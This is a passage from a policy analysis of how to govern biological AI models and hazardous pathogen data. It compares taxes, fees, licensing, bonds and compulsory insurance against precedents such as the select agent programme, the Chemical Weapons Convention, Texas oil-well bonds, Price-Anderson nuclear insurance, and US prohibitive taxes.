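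A related weakness, which Bloomfield and colleagues concede, is that the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because open data can move anywhere. Trump and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily evaluate what models might learn from private or state-controlled datasets.

In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a 2026 interview, Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, two of the scheme's designers, discuss enforcing it through conditions on NIH grants and a mandatory federal law. They stress US leadership because US laboratories generate most of the data that would fall in the higher levels. If so, a US rule would cover most new hazardous data even without a treaty. But it might also encourage other countries to produce such data themselves, especially if their scientists found it hard to get approval.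 Foreign researchers would therefore need access on fair terms, though each additional user increases the risk of a leak.

### Why a price is a poor way to control data

A corrective tax works best when harm rises with the amount of an activity. The harm from hazardous data depends instead on who holds a copy. A vaccine team might train a hundred models on a dataset inside a secure platform without adding much danger, while a thief needs to copy the file only once. A charge per use would cost the vaccine team a hundred times as much as the thief. A charge based on file size would be no better, because a small set of functional measurements might be more dangerous than a huge collection of ordinary sequences.

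A fee for access creates a different problem because it selects users by what they will pay. Suppose 200 groups want a dataset. With access, 199 of them would each produce research worth $1 million to society. The remaining group plans an attack, and giving it the data adds $1 billion of expected harm. Officials can't tell the groups apart without checking them, so a corrective tax equals the average expected harm, $5 million per group. No legitimate group would pay that, but the hostile group would if it had the money.

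Now suppose officials vet each group for $2,000. They wrongly refuse 5% of the legitimate groups and catch the hostile one 90% of the time. The table gives the value of the research minus the expected harm and the cost of vetting, in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Open access | −801 |
| Fee of $5 million, which the hostile group pays | −1,000 |
| No access for anyone | 0 |
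| Vetting | +89 |

The fee is worse than open access because it drives away only the useful researchers. If the hostile group can't afford it either, the fee has the same result as closing the dataset. Kang's cautious regulator worries about the same pattern, in which the most dangerous buyers are also the most willing to pay.

Vetting is better here only because it works fairly well. If officials caught the hostile group less than about 81% of the time, closing the dataset would be better. Nobody has measured how often identity and affiliation checks would catch such a group, which is a serious uncertainty for anyone who prefers controlled access to a complete ban.

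Kaplow and Shavell point out that a tax schedule can copy any limit. The government could charge approved users nothing and everyone else a billion dollars, but officials would still have to vet every applicant. The BDL scheme also limits quantity, for example by capping how much a user can download in a given time. These caps are meant to prevent bulk copying, and a user who stays below them isn't necessarily safe.

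### What a fee could still do

Secure platforms are expensive, particularly if they need enough chips to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build one and that usage fees help cover its running costs. Charging for use makes sense here because computing time is scarce and easy to measure.

Suppose a platform costs $20 million a year to run and has 400 approved users. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $50,000, which many university laboratories couldn't afford. If they paid by the hour instead, and 20 companies used 80% of the computing time, those companies would pay an average of $800,000 each and the other users about $10,500. The 1% tax on frontier training in the earlier example, which raised $99 million, could cover the whole cost, so small laboratories could use the platform for free. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project stressed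 that legitimate users should have free or low-cost access.

Governments could also use money to encourage safer releases. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide cheap or free hosting to developers who follow suitable access procedures. Suppose a university laboratory would pay $30,000 a year to run a model through an API and nothing to publish the weights. A hosting grant would remove the financial reason to publish the weights, and officials could offer it without estimating the model's expected harm. The laboratory would still have a professional reason to publish them as long as promotion committees gave more credit for open release.

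## The record of licensing, bonds and compulsory insurance

Biosecurity Data Levels and managed access to models are still proposals or voluntary schemes, so they have little track record. For decades, governments have controlled the risks from dangerous pathogens, chemical weapons, oil wells and nuclear power plants mainly through licences, quantity limits, bonds and compulsory insurance.

### Licences for dangerous pathogens

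The closest precedent for licensing a pathogen model is the US system for licensing work with the pathogens themselves. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces the rules to a 1996 law that required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. After the 2001 anthrax mailings, the USA PATRIOT Act restricted who could have access to the listed agents, and a 2002 bioterrorism law strengthened oversight further.

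The listed organisms and poisons are called select agents. They include the smallpox and Ebola viruses, anthrax bacteria and the toxin ricin, as well as agents that attack only animals or plants. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. An applicant names the agents, the people who will handle them, the planned research and the rooms where it will take place. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which usually lasts three years. The FBI also checks the records of everyone who applies for access, and those checks expire after three years too.

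The certificate covers only the work it describes. In 2024 officials approved 960 amendments to registrations, 551 of which changed the stated aims of a laboratory's research or the supporting documents. Laboratories also need permission before they send an agent to anyone else. A refused applicant cannot pay to go ahead, so the decision depends on who the applicants are and what they plan to do.

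At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people were allowed to handle select agents. Registered laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts that year. A release can mean that a worker was exposed to an agent, but none of the 273 made anyone ill. The programme has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers since it began in 2003, and no illness in the general public from work in regulated laboratories.

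It's hard to say how much the licences have done to prevent biological attacks. Such attacks were rare before 2003, so two decades with few or none would be likely even if the rules did nothing. The background checks led to 4,210 approvals in 2024 and barred 18 people, most often for unlawful immigration status. These checks can find a disqualifying record but not a hidden purpose. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist who died before any trial. He worked at an Army biodefence laboratory, and a licensing system is designed to admit people with such jobs.

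Approval can also be slow. In 2024 the programme was still considering twelve applications from earlier years, two of them from 2019. By the end of the year it had approved six, applicants had withdrawn two, and four were still waiting. Delays like these would be a serious problem for biological AI, where a model can be out of date within a year or two.

### What the rules cost researchers

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, used publication records to check whether the laws had damaged research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted each year's papers and their authors, mapped which institutions worked together, and compared the number of papers with the research money awarded. They found no general decline, as the number of papers grew after 2002, new authors joined, and more organisations collaborated.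 American scientists worked with foreign colleagues on more Ebola papers, but on fewer of the anthrax papers that did not involve live, virulent bacteria.

The large change was in cost. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that researchers published 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of funding before the laws and three afterwards. For Ebola the figure fell from 14 to six. The analysis used *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium, as a control. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that the cost of the research had risen by a factor of perhaps five for anthrax and two for Ebola.

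An anthrax paper therefore cost about $59,000 before the laws and $333,000 afterwards. If the rules caused the whole increase, they had the same effect on researchers as a tax of about 470% on anthrax papers and 130% on Ebola papers, except that the government collected no revenue. Licensing burdens honest laboratories with extra staff time, security and delay.

The rules probably didn't cause the whole increase. The government raised spending on these pathogens sharply in the same years, and new money goes into buildings, equipment and training before it produces papers. The best projects have also usually found funding already. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can show whether microbiology in general became more expensive, but not how a sudden increase in funding affects one small field.

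Some scientists worry that the expense makes people less safe. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* cites a suggestion by the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. The same objection applies to restrictions on pathogen models, which vaccine designers would use. But a laboratory that works with anthrax has to pay for containment rooms, locks and trained staff for as long as it keeps the bacteria. Reviewing a model's training data is a smaller job, so licensing models might raise costs much less than fivefold.

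### One tonne per country

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies its strictest rules to the chemicals in its Schedule 1, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a country to use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It also bars a country from ever holding more than one tonne of them in total or acquiring more than one tonne in a year.

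The one-tonne cap is a quantity limit in Weitzman's sense, and no country can buy the right to exceed it. If all 193 member countries held the full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3% of the more than 70,000 tonnes that governments declared under the treaty.

Oversight under the ceiling increases with the amount:

| Production of Schedule 1 chemicals | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Less than 100 g a year at one laboratory, not for protective purposes | No declaration to the treaty organisation and no inspection by it |
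| 100 g to 10 kg a year at one site, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Yearly declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| Up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes | The same, at one approved site in the country |
| Larger amounts | A single small-scale facility, with limits on the size of its equipment |

At the single facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, and the limit prevents factory-scale production. A country must also give 30 days' notice before it sends Schedule 1 chemicals abroad, except for tiny medical amounts of saxitoxin. It may send them only to another member of the treaty, and the receiving country can't pass them on.

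The limit is easy to defend because harm rises with the amount. A hundred grams of nerve agent could kill many people, but a hundred tonnes could supply an army. Exempting small laboratories therefore reduces safety only slightly and avoids a lot of paperwork. The same reasoning does not support exempting small pathogen models, because any number of attackers can use the same file, and a small file may be more dangerous than a large one. Governments could still copy the treaty's list of permitted purposes and its practice of putting the most dangerous work in one place.

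### Bonds for Texas oil wells

When an oil well runs dry, the operator has to plug it so that oil and salt water don't leak into the groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a small operator may prefer to go bankrupt and leave the well to the state, which calls it an orphan well. These operators are judgment-proof, like the small laboratories in the economic models.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post a bond or another financial guarantee. With a bond, an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the operator doesn't meet its obligations. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* section sets the sum at $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for more than ten but fewer than 100, and $250,000 for 100 or more, although the state commission that regulates the industry sets some amounts by rule. The insurer charges the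 operator a premium based on its finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). An operator with a bad record therefore pays more, and no official has to estimate its expected harm.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas records to measure the effects of the bond requirement. Each operator had to post a bond when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The commission had already assigned the renewal months and firms couldn't change them, so in any month of that year Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that didn't yet need them.

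*Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* shows that 16.5% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the year before the bond requirement, 28.3% in the year it took effect, and 8.4% in the year after. Among the largest fifth, about 7% left in each of the first two years and 4.3% in the third. A firm at the twentieth percentile earned about $27,000 a year, so a $25,000 bond was large for it.

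| Outcome | Change in Texas |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a firm leaves the industry | Up 5 to 7 percentage points while the rule took effect |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% in a comparison with Louisiana |

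Departing firms abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterwards. Most oil production continued, because many small firms transferred their leases to larger ones with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed operators that year, compared with 9% in the years before and after. The lost output came mainly from expensive wells, whose cost to society may have exceeded the value of their oil.

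The evidence for orphan wells and exits is strong, because the changes were large and coincided with the bonds. The evidence for blowouts is weaker. Boomhower had only statewide counts of blowouts, and they fell after the law passed in 2001 but before any firm had to post a bond. The comparison with Louisiana, which had no new requirement, also has a wide margin of error. He found that the commission's other rule changes of 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement.

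A bond also costs more than the loss the insurer expects to cover, because the insurer has to investigate each firm and charge for the work. The table leaves out this extra cost, which can drive out a firm that was worth keeping. In Texas, safer firms could take over the good wells, but if a university laboratory gives up an unprofitable vaccine model, there may be no one to take it over.

A bond works for a well because the harm is modest and the bond can cover much of it. It is much less suited to a pathogen model. If the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a $250,000 bond adds $25 to the laboratory's expected cost. A bond large enough to matter would require the same unaffordable premium as full insurance.

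A bond could do more if the laboratory forfeited it for breaking a condition that officials can check, as Texas operators do for leaving a well unplugged. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example had agreed to keep its model on its own server. Publishing the weights would save it $30,000 a year in hosting, but if it lost a $250,000 bond by doing so, it would take more than eight years to break even. Officials would only need to know whether the laboratory had published the file, not the odds of a pandemic. The bond wouldn't stop a thief, and collecting the money wouldn't bring the file back.

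### Pooled insurance for nuclear plants

Nuclear power is closer to the AI problem, since a severe accident is very unlikely and could cost more than any company owns. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by combining compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the cap helped encourage private investment.

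The insurance has two layers. Plant owners pay a yearly premium for $500 million of private cover. If an accident does more damage than that to the public, the owners of all the large reactors share the rest equally per reactor, up to about $158 million each (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Owners pay this second premium only after an accident. With 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15 billion, and the two together to about $15.5 billion. The law also allows a 5% surcharge for legal costs, which would bring the total above $16 billion, the figure the NRC gives.

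The cover a reactor must carry depends on its size. Under federal regulations (eCFR), some reactors with a thermal power of one to ten megawatts need only $2.5 million. Thermal power is a reasonable basis for the requirement because a small reactor contains less radioactive material to release. Training compute would be a poor basis for an AI developer's insurance, for the same reason it is a poor basis for a tax.

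The shared layer partly solves the judgment-proof problem, since the owners of 94 other reactors help pay when one fails. It also gives the owners a reason to monitor each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects its members' plants.

Critics object that the cap is a subsidy. If an accident did $200 billion of damage, plant owners would pay about $16 billion, and victims would have to rely on Congress for the rest. Owners get this protection free, and its value depends on the odds of such an accident. If the yearly chance is one in a million per reactor, the protection is worth about $184,000 per reactor each year. At one in 100,000, it is worth about $1.8 million. Both amounts are small next to the several hundred million dollars of electricity that a large reactor can sell in a year, but nobody can prove that either estimate of the odds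 is right.

The effect on safety may matter more than the money. The owner of the reactor that fails pays the same $158 million as every other owner, however large the damage. Defenders of the scheme can answer that the owner also loses an expensive plant, and that no plant may run without a licence and regular federal inspections. That answer is convincing, but it means that much of the safety comes from the licence, so the nuclear record is not evidence that compulsory insurance would be enough on its own.

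The industry's ability to pay also limits the size of the pool, and the $15.5 billion is not an estimate of what the worst accident would cost. Congress required the NRC to report by the end of 2021 on, among other things, the condition of the industry and the availability of private insurance. The NRC also discussed the burden that larger shared premiums might put on reactor owners.

A similar pool for biological AI would need members that could cover large losses. If 500 laboratories each promised $100,000, the pool would hold $50 million, which is trivial compared with the losses from a pandemic. A handful of frontier companies could promise tens of billions, but they would then be insuring models they hadn't built. They would probably ask for something in return, such as the power to inspect small laboratories or stop them from publishing.

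### Vials and files

Each of these schemes depends on knowing where the dangerous thing is. A laboratory that leaves the select agent programme has to prove that it destroyed its samples or sent them to another registered laboratory. It also has to report any sample it can't account for, which is how officials learned of the nine losses in 2024. Neither rule works well for an AI model. A developer can delete one copy of a file and keep another, and an inventory check won't detect a thief who copies the file, because the original is still there.

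Once a developer publishes a model, many people can hold copies, and a licence to possess it would be almost impossible to enforce. Licensing therefore has to apply before training, or at least before publication. Bonds and insurance also stop working as incentives after publication, because the developer can't take further precautions with copies that other people hold.

The comparison with select agents is much better while one organisation controls the only copy of a model. Software is easier to supervise in one respect, because a secure platform can log every request, whereas an inspector cannot see what a scientist did in the lab last week. The select agent programme's practice of approving a person for a stated purpose in a stated place would transfer well to models on such platforms, and its published yearly statistics might too.

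Turning a model's design into a virus still requires physical materials, and the rules on those materials continue to apply after the model is public. The select agent list covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a person who used a model to recreate Ebola without a registration would be breaking the law. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, points out that the rules cover only whole genomes and leave out shorter dangerous sequences. The list also can't include viruses that nobody has designed yet, which a more capable biological model might produce.

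### What current law requires of a small developer

None of the main AI laws on either side of the Atlantic licenses narrow biological models. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to general coverage, but its rules for model developers apply only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes systemic risk only for general-purpose models that used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a rough test, if it used more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 used more than 10²³ operations but fails the test because it generates DNA. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research.

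California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. The law counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as such a risk, but only when a frontier model provides it. Evo 2 and typical virus models fall far below the compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

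| Law | Main test | Does it cover a small developer of a narrow biological model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | General-purpose; presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Normally no |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| US select agent rules | Possession of a listed agent or its infectious genome | Only for laboratory samples, not for the model |
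| EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Products, including software, put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Yes if it sells the model; generally no if it gives away open-source software |

The 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, but since it was revoked, federal law has had nothing comparable. Lowering the state thresholds wouldn't fill the gap, because California's definition also covers only general-purpose models.

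Unlike the other rules, European product liability has no compute threshold. Under the revised directive, a person injured by defective software doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which is most of what university laboratories publish. Victims would also have to show that the model was defective, and a model that designs proteins well for everyone, including people who intend harm, may not be.

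Rules on gene synthesis apply to companies that sell DNA, so model developers have no duties under them. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders and customers. Because this was a condition of research grants, an attacker with private money could buy from a company that didn't screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2026, would have the Commerce Department write screening rules for DNA sellers. Screening would cover buyers whatever model they had used, and small developers could still publish their models.

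Most proposals to require approval for AI models still apply only above a frontier compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before they deploy an advanced system, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Like a compute tax, the bill would not cover a small pathogen model, because training one takes too little compute.

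Some bills would expand developers' liability and others would limit it. In 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, a bill to protect developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train from liability for mass deaths and other very large harms, if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. This protection resembles the liability cap in the Price-Anderson Act, but without the insurance pool that pays victims.

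The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. It has no compute threshold, so it could cover the developer of a narrow model. But it doesn't require developers to carry insurance or post a bond, so it would do little to deter a laboratory that couldn't pay damages.

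## Taxes used to prohibit: history, law and dangerous categories of AI

Most bills that would require approval for AI models leave out the small laboratories that build biological models. A legislature that wanted to stop those laboratories from publishing a dangerous model could write a broader licensing law or set a tax so high that nobody would pay it. The US Congress has set such taxes several times, usually because it doubted that it could ban the activity directly. The Constitution gives the federal government only certain listed powers, and the power to tax is among the broadest.

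These taxes help to test the objection that a domain-differentiated tax, such as a special rate for models trained on pathogen data, is category regulation under another name.

### Matches, margarine and child labour

Around 1900, many match factories used white phosphorus, a cheap chemical whose fumes destroyed workers' jawbones. Several European governments agreed in 1906 to ban its use in matches. Members of Congress doubted that they had the power to ban making matches within a single state, so in 1912 they imposed a tax of two cents per hundred white phosphorus matches, far more than the matches cost to make, and banned imports and exports. The tax took effect in July 1913, and American companies stopped making the matches.

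White phosphorus matches were easy for Congress to prohibit through a tax. A safer chemical did the same job, and the Diamond Match Company had given up its patent on it in 1911. There were few factories, and a chemist could tell whether a match contained white phosphorus. Congress didn't have to work out how much harm each match did, because the aim was to end production. But the law covered only matches, and in the 1920s investigators found the same jaw disease among workers who made fireworks with white phosphorus.

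From 1902, the United States taxed margarine at ten cents a pound if the maker had coloured it yellow to look like butter, and at a quarter of a cent if it was white. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *McCray v. United States* (1904). Companies later sold white margarine with a packet of dye for customers to mix in at home. A developer could similarly avoid a surcharge on pathogen data by publishing a general model and letting others train it further on virus sequences.

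Congress lost the next big case, which was over a tax on child labour. In 1918 the Supreme Court had struck down a law that kept the products of child labour out of interstate commerce. In 1919 Congress responded with a tax of 10% of yearly net profit on any company that employed children under 14 in a factory or under 16 in a mine, or had 14- and 15-year-olds work more than eight hours a day in a factory. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina, which had employed a boy under 14, paid about $6,300 under protest and sued to get the money back.

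In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), the Supreme Court decided that a federal tax on companies that employed children was a penalty, which Congress had no power to impose. Chief Justice Taft pointed out that the law set detailed rules for businesses and charged heavily for any violation. A company owed 10% of its annual profits whether it employed 500 children for a year or one child for a day. An employer who didn't know a child was underage owed nothing, and Taft thought that a test of knowledge was a feature of penalties, not taxes. The law also let Labor Department officials inspect the factories, although the Treasury collected taxes.

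A surcharge on pathogen models could easily have the same features. Biologists from a health agency would probably have to inspect the training data, and lawmakers might well want to excuse a developer who downloaded a mislabelled dataset.

### A $200 tax with a licence attached

The National Firearms Act of 1934 combined a high tax with a registry. Anyone who made or transferred a machine gun, a silencer, or a short-barreled rifle or shotgun owed $200. Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas put that at roughly $5,000 in today's money in his 2026 ruling in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. The ruling also describes how buyers had to supply fingerprints and a photograph, then wait for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to approve the application before taking the weapon. Possessing an unregistered weapon could bring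 ten years in prison.

The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), after a dealer hadn't paid the separate $200 yearly tax on dealers. Only 27 dealers had paid that tax in 1934. The Court reasoned that every tax discourages what it falls on to some degree, and it declined to look for hidden motives behind a law that raised some revenue. It found the registration rules lawful because they helped the government collect the tax. In *United States v. Doremus* (1919), the Court had already accepted detailed rules on the supply of opium and cocaine because they accompanied a tax of one dollar a year.

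Even a trivial tax can support a licensing system. The firearms tax became much less of an obstacle because Congress never raised it from $200, and inflation removed about 96% of its value. According to The Trace's *Major Parts of the 1934 National Firearms Act Have Been Suspended*, the federal registry lists nearly seven million silencers and about 1.4 million short-barreled rifles and shotguns. When Congress wanted to stop civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns in 1986, it passed a ban.

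A fixed charge on pathogen models would also weaken with inflation, or if the models became more valuable. If a new technique made each model ten times as valuable to its developer, a prohibitive charge might become an ordinary business expense.

### When the rate fell to zero

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned a law that told most Americans to buy health insurance or make a payment, which Congress had called a penalty. The Supreme Court upheld the payment as a tax. Chief Justice Roberts noted that it could never exceed the price of insurance, that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collected it by ordinary means, and that nobody's liability depended on what they knew. Officials expected about four million people a year to pay, and someone who paid had broken no law. The payment also raised some revenue, which Roberts called the essential feature of any tax.

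In 2017 Congress cut to zero the payment owed by people without health insurance. A federal appeals court then held that the requirement to buy insurance could no longer stand as a tax. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in 2021 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and it did not decide the tax question.

The same question arose with firearms. In July 2025 Congress cut the $200 tax to zero, effective January 2026, for silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and a group of unusual concealable guns. It kept the tax on machine guns and destructive devices, and kept the registration rules for all of these items. Gun owners, manufacturers and 15 states sued.

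On August 5, 2026, Hendrix ruled for the challengers. He reasoned that a rule resting on the taxing power has to help raise revenue, and that registering untaxed weapons raises none. The government had argued that registration helped it collect the yearly tax on dealers and manufacturers. Hendrix rejected this because that tax has its own registration system, in another section of the Act. He also refused to uphold the rules under Congress's power over interstate commerce, because Congress hadn't relied on that power when it wrote them.

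The ruling protects only the people and groups that sued, but CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* reports that it covers future members of the gun groups, one of which charges $25 a year. President Trump decided not to appeal, although some Justice Department lawyers disagreed with the ruling. On October 9, ATF stopped requiring approval or registration for these weapons nationwide. National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* describes this as a choice about enforcement, not an admission that the ruling binds the agency beyond the plaintiffs. The Act is still law, and a later administration could enforce it again.

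No higher court has reviewed Hendrix's reasoning, so it is weak authority. Buckeye Firearms Association's *BFA and partners ask court to strike down NFA rules on suppressors* describes a parallel suit that began in Kentucky in February 2026, so another judge may rule differently. Still, the episode shows how a safety rule can disappear when it depends on a tax. Background checks on silencer buyers continue because they come from the Gun Control Act of 1968, which Congress tied to interstate commerce.

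Suppose Congress put a surcharge on pathogen models and required developers to register those models so that the IRS could collect it. A later Congress could end the registry just by cutting the surcharge to zero. A general tax on compute might not be enough to support the registry, since Hendrix wouldn't let the tax on dealers support rules that went with a different tax. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by also relying on the commerce power, which very probably covers software that people download across state lines.

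The Supreme Court considered the reverse question in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president regulate imports. The Court held that a power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them. The case was about what Congress had delegated to the president, so it doesn't limit Congress. But an AI agency with general authority to regulate dangerous models probably couldn't impose a surcharge on them. Congress would have to set the rates or clearly delegate the power to set them.

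### The ozone tax

The best counter-example to the claim that category taxes are disguised bans is the US tax on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Congress passed it in 1989, two years after governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit these chemicals. From 1990 the tax on each pound was a base rate multiplied by an ozone-depletion factor:

tax per pound = base rate × ozone-depletion factor

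The tax on a pound of an ozone-depleting chemical was a base rate multiplied by a factor. The factor came from scientists' estimates of how much ozone a pound of the chemical destroys, compared with a pound of CFC-11, a common refrigerant and foam-blowing agent. The base rate rose from $1.37 to $5.35 by 1995, when the tax per pound was $5.35 on CFC-11, $53.50 on halon-1301 (a fire-extinguishing gas with a factor of 10) and about 54 cents on methyl chloroform (a solvent with a factor of 0.1).

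Congress had to list the chemicals, so this was a tax on categories. Within the list, though, the tax rose with the number of pounds and the damage each pound did. A company that switched from a chemical with a damage factor of 1 to one with a factor of 0.1 cut its tax per pound by 90% without needing permission. Nobody knew the exact dollar value of the damage, and Congress chose the base rate partly to raise revenue, but the ratios between chemicals had a reasonably good scientific basis.

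Alongside the tax, the government capped production and tightened the caps every few years until they ended nearly all US production of new CFCs in 1996. The caps made the remaining chemicals scarce, which raised their price, and the tax took some of the extra profit that producers would otherwise have made. The tax brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the early 1990s. Stavins has suggested that the tax may at times have restrained production more than the caps did, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

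Biological AI has no equivalent of the ozone-depletion factor, because RAND's index ranks tools without measuring how much more dangerous one is than another. If researchers could measure those ratios, a tax on pathogen models could resemble the ozone tax much more closely, but it would still lack a good measure of quantity, since no one counts the copies of a published file.

### Two tests for telling a tax from a ban

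The legal scholar Robert Cooter, in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), defined a price as a payment for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. He argued that officials should set a price if they can measure the harm an activity does to others but don't know how much of it people should do. If they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm, they should set a standard and punish those who break it.

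Developers also respond differently to taxes and fines. If a model is worth $5 million to its developer, the developer will publish it under a $3 million tax but not under an $8 million one, so an error in the tax can change the outcome. If publishing is instead illegal and certain to be fined, the developer complies whether the fine is $20 million or $50 million. Officials can therefore be badly wrong about the size of a fine, but they have to put the line between legal and illegal in the right place.

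By Cooter's test, officials should lean towards standards for narrow high-hazard models, because estimates of the harm vary by a factor of a hundred or more, while officials can check some conduct, such as whether a developer left out a listed set of virus sequences or kept a model on its own server. But officials may be wrong about which conduct matters, which is also the main uncertainty about Biosecurity Data Levels.

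Cooter returned to the subject with Neil Siegel in *Not the Power to Destroy* (2012), written during the dispute over health insurance. They say a pure penalty condemns the conduct, costs more than people usually gain from it, and is higher when the conduct is deliberate or repeated. A pure tax permits the conduct, costs less than the usual gain, and is the same whatever the person's intent. Many real charges mix these features, and Cooter and Siegel classify those by their effect. A charge is a tax if it discourages an activity without ending it and therefore raises money, and a penalty if it prevents the activity and raises little or nothing.

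Under this test, the match tax is clearly a penalty, while the insurance payment is a tax because millions of people were likely to pay it. The firearms tax was close to a penalty in 1934, because few buyers would pay the equivalent of $5,000 for a silencer. By 2025 it was a tax on a popular product, although Congress hadn't changed the amount. Courts applying the test to the same AI surcharge ten years apart might therefore reach different answers.

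### Three designs for pathogen data

The tests are easier to judge on particular proposals. Suppose a government already taxes training compute at 10% of its cost, and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations. It is considering three additions:

- a rate ten times as high for any model trained on pathogen data
- the same higher rate, but with a waiver for developers whose safeguards officials have approved
- a charge of $100 million on every model trained on pathogen data

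The table compares them with the ozone tax.

| Question | Ozone tax | Tenfold surcharge | Surcharge with waiver | $100 million charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies? | Congress, using scientists' damage factors | Officials who decide what counts as pathogen data | The same officials, who also approve safeguards | Officials who decide what counts as pathogen data |
| Does payment buy permission? | Yes, within the production caps | Yes | Yes, to go without safeguards | Only for the very rich |
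| Is revenue expected? | Yes | Very little | Only from developers without approval | Almost none |
| What varies within the category? | Pounds sold and damage per pound | Training compute | Compute and approval of safeguards | Nothing |

**The tenfold surcharge** is a tax by either test, but it would change little. A model that needs 10²⁰ operations costs $1,000 in compute, so the surcharge would raise its tax from $100 to $1,000. If each of the 38 models in Epoch AI's database that used GISAID sequences needed 10²⁰ operations, the surcharged tax would bring in $38,000 in total, less than the cost of one $50,000 expert review. A developer that used as much compute as Evo 2's would owe $22.5 million instead of $2.25 million if it trained on pathogen data. The surcharge would therefore cost large developers the most, whatever their models could do.

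Like category regulation, this design requires officials to do the difficult work of deciding which datasets count. It then charges a tax based on compute, which has little to do with the danger. Two laboratories could use the same virus data and the same amount of compute, one to design vaccines and the other to predict how a virus might escape them, and pay the same tax.

The surcharge with a waiver is closer to regulation, since the government tells developers how to behave and charges those who don't. It works only if the surcharge is large enough. The small laboratory would save $900 by getting approval, but running the model on its own server might cost $30,000 a year, so it would pay the surcharge and publish the file. For the waiver to cover one year of hosting, the surcharged rate would have to be more than thirty times the cost of the compute. At that rate, a developer with a $22.5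 million training run would owe more than $675 million if it went without approval.

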